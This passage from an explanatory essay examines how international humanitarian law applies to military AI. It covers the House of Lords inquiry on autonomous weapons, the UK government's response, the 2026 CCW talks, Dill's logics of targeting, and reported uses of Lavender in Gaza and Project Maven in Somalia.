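2. What would the system infer from it, and could it treat the sign as a ruse?
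3. How high a risk of error would the system tolerate?
4. If it was not confident enough to attack, could it gather more information?

The answers depend largely on standards that people programmed into the system, perhaps months earlier, so an investigator would have to examine those choices as well as the decision to launch.

Van Benthem's remedy is better information, which she argues existing law already requires states to produce. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and another rule in the treaty requires attackers to verify their targets. The results help establish when an army must hold its fire, either because the target may be civilian or because the weapon cannot be aimed at a specific military objective in that setting. Later reviews should then draw on experience from each attack.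 The scheme depends on the quality of the testing. It also relies on an unclear rule, since states have not settled whether launching an indiscriminate weapon is always a breach or only when the commander understood what the weapon would do.

### What counts as intervention

Under most definitions, an autonomous weapon attacks without further human intervention. Van Benthem told the committee that this part of the definition worried her. If an operator sees a target on a screen and presses "approve" out of a habit of trusting the machine, a person has intervened, at least nominally. Some states would not count this as intervention and would still classify the weapon as autonomous.

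If any button press counts as human control, a government can avoid rules on autonomous weapons by adding a button. Requiring careful deliberation creates a different problem, because the same equipment could be autonomous when its operators are busy but not when they have time to think. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems but includes landmines, which strike whoever sets them off and need no AI.

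Deverell thought Britain should adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, since it was odd to have a policy of not owning them without saying what they were. Van Benthem was more cautious, because a definition that makes sense today may make little sense later. She preferred a common understanding of the weapons' characteristics to the kind of definition that states use for chemical weapons.

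### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Lord Hamilton suggested that a war crimes charge was the only sanction for breaking IHL. Van Benthem distinguished individual responsibility for war crimes from state responsibility. National or international courts may try individuals for certain serious breaches. A state is automatically responsible when it breaks its international obligations, even if no court convicts anyone. If the grain driver's death breached IHL, the state that launched the drone would be responsible even if the commander had committed no crime. State responsibility partly answers Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible, though it does not identify an individual who deserves punishment.

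Other states can respond to a breach by bringing a case if a court has jurisdiction, using reporting procedures or criticizing it publicly. They can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach. Van Benthem called these ways to "get" compliance. Deverell agreed with the rest of her answer but objected to "get", saying they were only means to "seek compliance".

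Lord Hamilton then mentioned a drone pilot who, he said, had killed many people at a wedding party in Afghanistan and never faced charges. Van Benthem did not comment on the case, but said that a violation can occur even if nobody enforces the law. She later conceded much of Deverell's point, saying that enforcement is uneven. Britain has accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, while Russia and China have not.

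### The Lords report and the government's answer

The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee published its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. ELAC (2023) announced that the report cited van Benthem and drew on her written and oral evidence.

Some of the recommendations fit van Benthem's approach. The committee wanted the government to show that its weapons could comply with IHL, and to set thresholds for re-reviewing weapons that kept learning after deployment. It went further than she had on other points, calling for "meaningful human control" in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deployed. It also proposed to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that attacks "without further intervention by an operator", but this definition does not answer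 her question about intervention.

The largest difference was over a treaty. The committee wanted states to agree quickly on an effective international instrument that would prohibit weapons unable to comply with IHL. Elizabeth Minor of the campaign group Article 36 had also argued for new law in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* to the inquiry (Minor, 2023). Van Benthem had warned that major military powers would stay out of a binding treaty, and that negotiating one might suggest that existing law was inadequate. She preferred to clarify the existing rules, and called a British proposal for a manual on how IHL applies to these weapons "a fantastic idea".

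In its February 2024 *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK Government refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Ministers feared that campaigners would use one as the starting point for a ban, and that a ban might cover systems capable of autonomy even if their users had disabled it. Computer Weekly reported that the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, repeated the refusal in the Lords, saying that defining the weapons "will not strengthen their lawful use".

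Ministers also rejected the call for a new instrument, saying IHL already regulates new weapons effectively. They accepted the need for meaningful human control, but said its form should vary with the setting. A high-speed air defence system might need more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. They agreed that a weapon needs another legal review if an update materially changes it.

The government said its commitment to human control derives from Britain's obligations under international law. Van Benthem and Deverell had both told the committee that IHL does not explicitly require human control. The two positions are compatible if the government meant that control is a way to comply with the law's specific rules. But ministers also said they opposed autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and without a definition of either term, it is hard to tell whether a particular weapon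 would break that promise.

### The talks in Geneva

Van Benthem told the Lords that she expected states to keep discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW but did not expect them to reach a binding agreement there. The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. She noted that supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states had done when they banned cluster munitions.

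Deverell saw no need for a treaty and accused some of its supporters of contradicting themselves. If autonomous weapons cannot comply with IHL, he argued, they are already illegal and new rules are unnecessary. The ICRC answers that new rules can specify which weapons are unlawful and set clear limits for the rest. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people. It would limit the targets, duration and area of other autonomous weapons, and allow them only where civilians are not present. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before the weapons were widely used. Deverell's argument works against people who say that every autonomous weapon is already illegal, but the ICRC does not make that claim.

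Support for a treaty grew during 2026. At a session of the CCW's expert group in March, the number of states in favour of negotiating from the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript of the chair's remarks. The CCW's review conference in November was to decide what to do next.

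Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules. On 21 November, states instead agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

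Van Benthem's forecast has held up so far. The states that want a treaty can wait until 2028 or negotiate without the countries that oppose one. Deverell doubted that a change of forum would help, because states that reject a ban in the CCW would not sign one elsewhere. Before the conference, Blanchard argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that political declarations or guidance on existing law could influence what states do even without a treaty. Such guidance is close to the clarification van Benthem wanted, although she warned that promising to clarify the law could become an excuse for delay.

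### Akande and the law on armed drones

Akande's main work on drones deals with aircraft that people fly remotely. In *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (2016), he, Christof Heyns, Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne and Thompson Chengeta argued that a drone strike must satisfy every body of international law that applies to it. These are the law on when a state may use force abroad, human rights law and, if there is an armed conflict, IHL.

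For example, a government might invite a foreign state to kill a militant on its territory. The invitation can mean that the strike does not violate the territory's sovereignty, but the government cannot waive the militant's right to life, because that right belongs to the militant. If there is no armed conflict, the more permissive targeting rules of IHL do not apply, and the foreign state may kill only in the much narrower circumstances that human rights law allows.

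This framework does not depend on who or what selects the target, so it would apply equally to an autonomous drone. Even a drone that never misidentified anyone could be used illegally if the state had no right to use force there. Van Benthem similarly urged the Lords to look beyond IHL to human rights law.

### The Oxford Process

ELAC works on cyber operations through the Oxford Process. Akande convenes it with Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University in Philadelphia, and van Benthem belongs to its core team. The organisers hold workshops on a particular kind of cyber operation, draft a short statement of the law that already applies to it, and invite international lawyers to sign in a personal capacity.

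The first statement, from May 2020, concerned cyber attacks on health care during the Covid-19 pandemic. More than a hundred lawyers signed it. According to the statement, international law prohibits states from carrying out cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for essential medical services in other countries. A state that knows, or should know, that such an operation is coming from its territory must take feasible measures to stop it. Because of the words "should know", ignorance is not always an excuse, as in van Benthem's broad interpretation.

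Four more statements covered vaccine research, foreign interference in elections, information operations and ransomware. None of the five is specifically about AI, though the rules they describe would apply to a state that used AI to carry out such an operation.

The statements do not bind states. The International Court of Justice may use the writings of leading scholars only as a subsidiary aid in determining what the law is. A statement with many signatures is evidence that specialists agree, and it carries more weight if governments adopt its wording. When a bishop on the Lords committee asked about expert manuals, van Benthem said they were helpful but questioned how far governments would accept the work of people who do not represent states.

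Microsoft's part in starting the process raises a question about its independence. The company sells software and cloud services that state hackers attack, so it benefits from rules that restrain states. It might also prefer statements with little about the duties of technology companies. Each lawyer can refuse to sign a text, which offers some protection against a sponsor's influence, but less against its influence on which topics the organisers choose.

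## How militaries choose targets, and what AI changes

IHL limits what armed forces may attack. In *Legitimate Targets?*, Dill examines whether it also changes what they do attack, using American air warfare from 1965 to 2003. The United States bombed North Vietnam largely without considering IHL. Legal considerations had some influence on the war against Iraq in 1991, and by 2003 they governed the whole air campaign. Yet critics condemned the harm to Iraqi civilians, while other commentators praised the campaign's precision and respect for the law. Dill sees two ready explanations. Either the American military broke the law whenever it was inconvenient, or the law permits conduct that much of the public finds unacceptable.

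She sets two tests for whether the law is effective. The law has "behavioural relevance" if it leads a military to act differently than it would have on its interests and moral beliefs alone. An air force that spares hospitals only because it wants to save bombs conforms to the law, but the law has not changed its behaviour. The law has "normative success" if the difference it makes leads to conduct people consider legitimate.

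Dill chose to study recent American bombing, which is both a hard and an easy test of whether international law can restrain states. One would expect the law to have the least effect in war, but within war one would expect it to have the most effect on this bombing, because lawyers were so closely involved. If the law failed there, it would probably fail elsewhere too, but its success would be weaker evidence about armed forces with few lawyers.

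Dill's finding challenges the assumption that more law means more restraint. According to Oxford's summary of the book, IHL prescribes choosing targets by what she calls the logic of sufficiency, but greater use of law in American air warfare led to targeting by the logic of efficiency instead.

### A power station under two logics

Under the logic of sufficiency, an army may attack only what bears directly on defeating the enemy's armed forces. Dill (2015) divides this logic into two commands in *The 21st-Century Belligerent’s Trilemma*. "Sequencing" requires an army to pursue military victory first and its political goals afterwards. "Containment" requires it to attack only things one causal step from the fighting. Bombing a company that feeds the enemy's soldiers takes two steps, because the soldiers must first go hungry and then fight less well. A power station that supplies the armed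 forces is one step away, because soldiers use the electricity to fight.

Under the logic of efficiency, an army picks the targets that will achieve its political goals fastest. A radical version would allow attacks on anyone. The moderate version, which Dill finds in American doctrine, still distinguishes military objectives from civilian ones but counts many more things as military.

A power station might supply both an air-defence base and a city of 500,000 people. Both logics allow an attack on it. For a planner who follows sufficiency, the only gain is that the base loses power. Under the rule of proportionality, the planner must weigh that gain against the civilian harm caused by the blackout in the city. If cutting one transmission line would shut down the base and leave the city's lights on, the planner should cut the line.

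A planner who follows efficiency wants the enemy government to negotiate. A dark city puts pressure on that government, so the blackout, which counts against the attack under sufficiency, becomes a reason to bomb the station. Cutting the line would achieve less. If the station supplied only homes, sufficiency would rule out the attack, but the planner who follows efficiency could still defend it by arguing that electricity sustains public support for the war.

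Dill gives two examples of the second kind of reasoning. In 1999 NATO bombed civilian industry and infrastructure in Serbia to push the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, back to negotiations. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, roughly 9 per cent of air strikes were meant to stop the regime from commanding its forces and governing the country.

### Is efficient bombing legal?

American legal manuals moved in the same direction. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, defines a military objective partly by its "effective contribution to military action". A 2003 American instruction also included things that contribute to the enemy's "war-sustaining capability", and since 2010 the army's handbooks for lawyers have allowed attacks on objects that help a state to wage war. Dill thinks this last wording could cover a country's entire civilian infrastructure. The Department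 of Defense produces both the legal manuals and the military doctrine, which helps explain how the list of targets could grow even as lawyers reviewed targets more closely.

Some specialists in military law doubt that the wording matters. Hays Parks called the dispute an intellectual argument about semantics with no real practical effect, and Michael Schmitt maintained that the term "war-sustaining" had not led to problematic target choices. But Dill points out that the handbooks of 2006 to 2008 listed power, industry and transport as military objectives without qualification, although under the Protocol each needs a specific link to military action. This is good evidence that the definition widened, but it is harder to show that the change affected particular strikes, since planners might have chosen the same targets under the old wording.

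Dill's reading of the law is also open to dispute. She accepts that the Protocol's text does not settle how close the link to the fighting must be. She argues from the principle that IHL applies equally to both sides, whatever they are fighting for, so "military advantage" must refer to military victory in general rather than depend on each side's political goals. A government that rejects this inference can regard much efficient bombing as lawful.

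Dill also does not claim that sufficiency saves lives. Efficient bombing may shorten a war while making each strike more dangerous to civilians, and she thinks no one can establish which effect is larger.

### What people expect of armies

Legality and public approval can come apart. Dill argues that people across many cultures now expect force to fall only on those who are morally liable to it, an idea close to McMahan's view of who may be killed in war. She considers this impossible in practice, because an army cannot account for the moral liability of each individual on the other side. A state therefore has three unattractive options, which make up the trilemma of her title:

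- give up large-scale force to meet public expectations;
- fight efficiently, against both the law and those expectations;
- obey the law, which is inefficient and which the public will still see as illegitimate.

Opinion research gives some evidence of what people expect. Dill cites an analysis of American polls that found a double standard, with Americans feeling losses among their own troops more keenly than deaths among foreign civilians or enemy soldiers. She also studies the attitudes of people affected by conflict in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Iraq. Her published profiles mention no survey about AI.

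Such a survey would be easy to design. Half the respondents could read about a strike in which an officer picked the target, and the other half about one in which software did, with the same number of civilian deaths in both. If respondents approved less of the software's strike, that would support Sparrow's claim that people find something degrading in being killed by a machine. The result would not make the strike illegal, because the law depends on what states have accepted, and it would not show what soldiers do under fire.

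### The "Algorithms of War" panel

ELAC and Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, held a panel on AI in armed conflict at the Blavatnik School on 9 April 2024, with Dill as moderator. The University of Oxford's *Algorithms of War* lists four other speakers: Simpson, Brianna Rosen, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Joel Rosenthal, Carnegie Council's president. Carnegie Council's *Algorithms of War* (2024) includes the panel's questions about the trade-offs in using AI and the safeguards civilians need, but not the speakers' answers. Simpson had already argued in print for regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them.

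Rosen had explained her position two weeks earlier in an interview with Carnegie Council, *When the War Machine Decides* (2024). The interviewer introduced her as a strategy and policy fellow at Oxford and a senior fellow at the online journal Just Security, but did not name ELAC or any Oxford department. She had worked on the US National Security Council under President Obama, and her interest in military AI grew out of her research on drones.

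Rosen thinks the debate about autonomous weapons distracts from systems that are already doing harm with people "fully in the loop". Her main concern is speed. Israel attacked about 25,000 targets in the first two months of the war in Gaza, more than four times as many as in its previous wars there. In the past, she said, the Israeli military would run out of known targets. AI removed that limit and expanded the targets to include junior operatives whose deaths made little military difference, while leaving less time to verify each target.

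She drew two lessons from American drone strikes. Because drones made it easier to use force, governments used it in more places and for longer. Precise weapons also still killed the wrong people when the intelligence was wrong, as in the Kabul strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Rosen accepts that AI could reduce civilian harm in principle. Commanders could use the time it saves to pause, review targets more carefully and consider alternatives to force, but she doubts they will. She said she could imagine no counterfactual in which AI had saved lives in Gaza, where more than 31,000 people had died by then. The death toll alone cannot establish that, since Israel might have bombed as heavily with older methods. Her point about speed is stronger, because AI changed how quickly the military could find new targets.

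### Lavender

Days before the panel, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published a report on an Israeli system called Lavender. The report relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence (Karner, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, 2024). Lavender combines data about a person and estimates whether they belong to Hamas (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). A related system, Habsora or "the Gospel", marks buildings. Both are decision-support systems because people approve the attacks.

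Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* recounts the +972 report that Israeli personnel knew Lavender had a 10 per cent false positive rate and still used its list of more than 30,000 people. If one in ten of those people was not a militant, the list wrongly included about 3,000. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported human reviews that lasted 20 seconds. An officer can hardly check the intelligence on a stranger in that time, so the approval would be close to a formality, which is what critics of weak human control worry about.

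The most serious allegation is about army policy, not the software. Common Dreams reported that, according to two of the sources, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in the early weeks for each junior operative Lavender marked. Even if Lavender had correctly identified 100 junior operatives, a limit of 15 would have permitted 1,500 civilian deaths. Fortune (2024) reported that the sources told +972 the army also used unguided bombs on these men because it considered them low-value targets. Better identification would not correct either decision. Experts consulted for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also attributed the deaths to deliberate human choices.

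The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which analysts then had to examine independently. It has acknowledged using AI to speed up targeting. The dispute is mainly about how thorough the analysts' checks were, and records of their review times and errors would be better evidence than either side's account.

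Human Rights Watch (2024) raised a separate problem, finding that four digital tools used in Gaza depended on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warned that the tools could lead Israeli forces to violate the rules of distinction and precautions. Even a careful analyst who checked one such tool against another could be misled.

Dill has often commented on Gaza, including on attacks on a hospital and on journalists, but none of the Blavatnik School of Government's short summaries of those comments mentions AI. Her two logics can still be applied to Lavender, though the conclusions here are inferences from her work, not positions she has taken on the system. Under sufficiency, junior rank alone would not protect a genuine fighter, but the small military gain from killing him would justify very little civilian harm. Even a version of Lavender that made no errors would not meet the public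 expectation Dill describes, because belonging to an armed group is not the same as being morally liable to be killed.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them pupils, according to Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). American officials confirmed that analysts in the Iran campaign used AI to help identify potential targets (Völkerrechtsblog, *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, 2026). But according to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry reportedly blamed outdated target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officials thought an AI error unlikely.

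Dill told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that verifying a target's status is a legal requirement, not a recommendation. She told the Washington Post that the strike would be a very serious violation of international law even if it resulted from misidentification. The Blavatnik School of Government's summaries of both comments do not mention AI.

Her point about verification applies whether or not software was involved. If a database still lists a school as part of a naval base, an analyst and a program will both repeat the mistake unless someone looks for newer evidence. Software that produces targets faster makes the problem worse if the number of people checking them stays the same.

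### Early American use of AI in Somalia

There is little statistical evidence on whether AI targeting makes civilians safer. One of the few attempts to find some concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and other imagery. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the programme reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which one can calculate the death rate in the third row:

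| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. At the old death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate accounts for the other 19.

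Neither part of the increase can be attributed to Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration relaxed the rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. The counts are also minimums and depend on what people in Somalia reported.

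The figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes visibly safer, although it may have prevented some deaths that the other changes would have caused. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, early versions of the software detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These accuracy figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained it on footage from there.

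A correct detection can also lead to harm. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The detection did not establish who was inside, and the ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that a passenger named Barakat, who said he was a farm labourer on his way home, lost an arm and that his two friends died. The American military rejected his claim.

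To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that did and did not use it, under the same rules and in similar places, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Testing Palantir's claims would require that information too. The company, which supplies Maven's main software, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.
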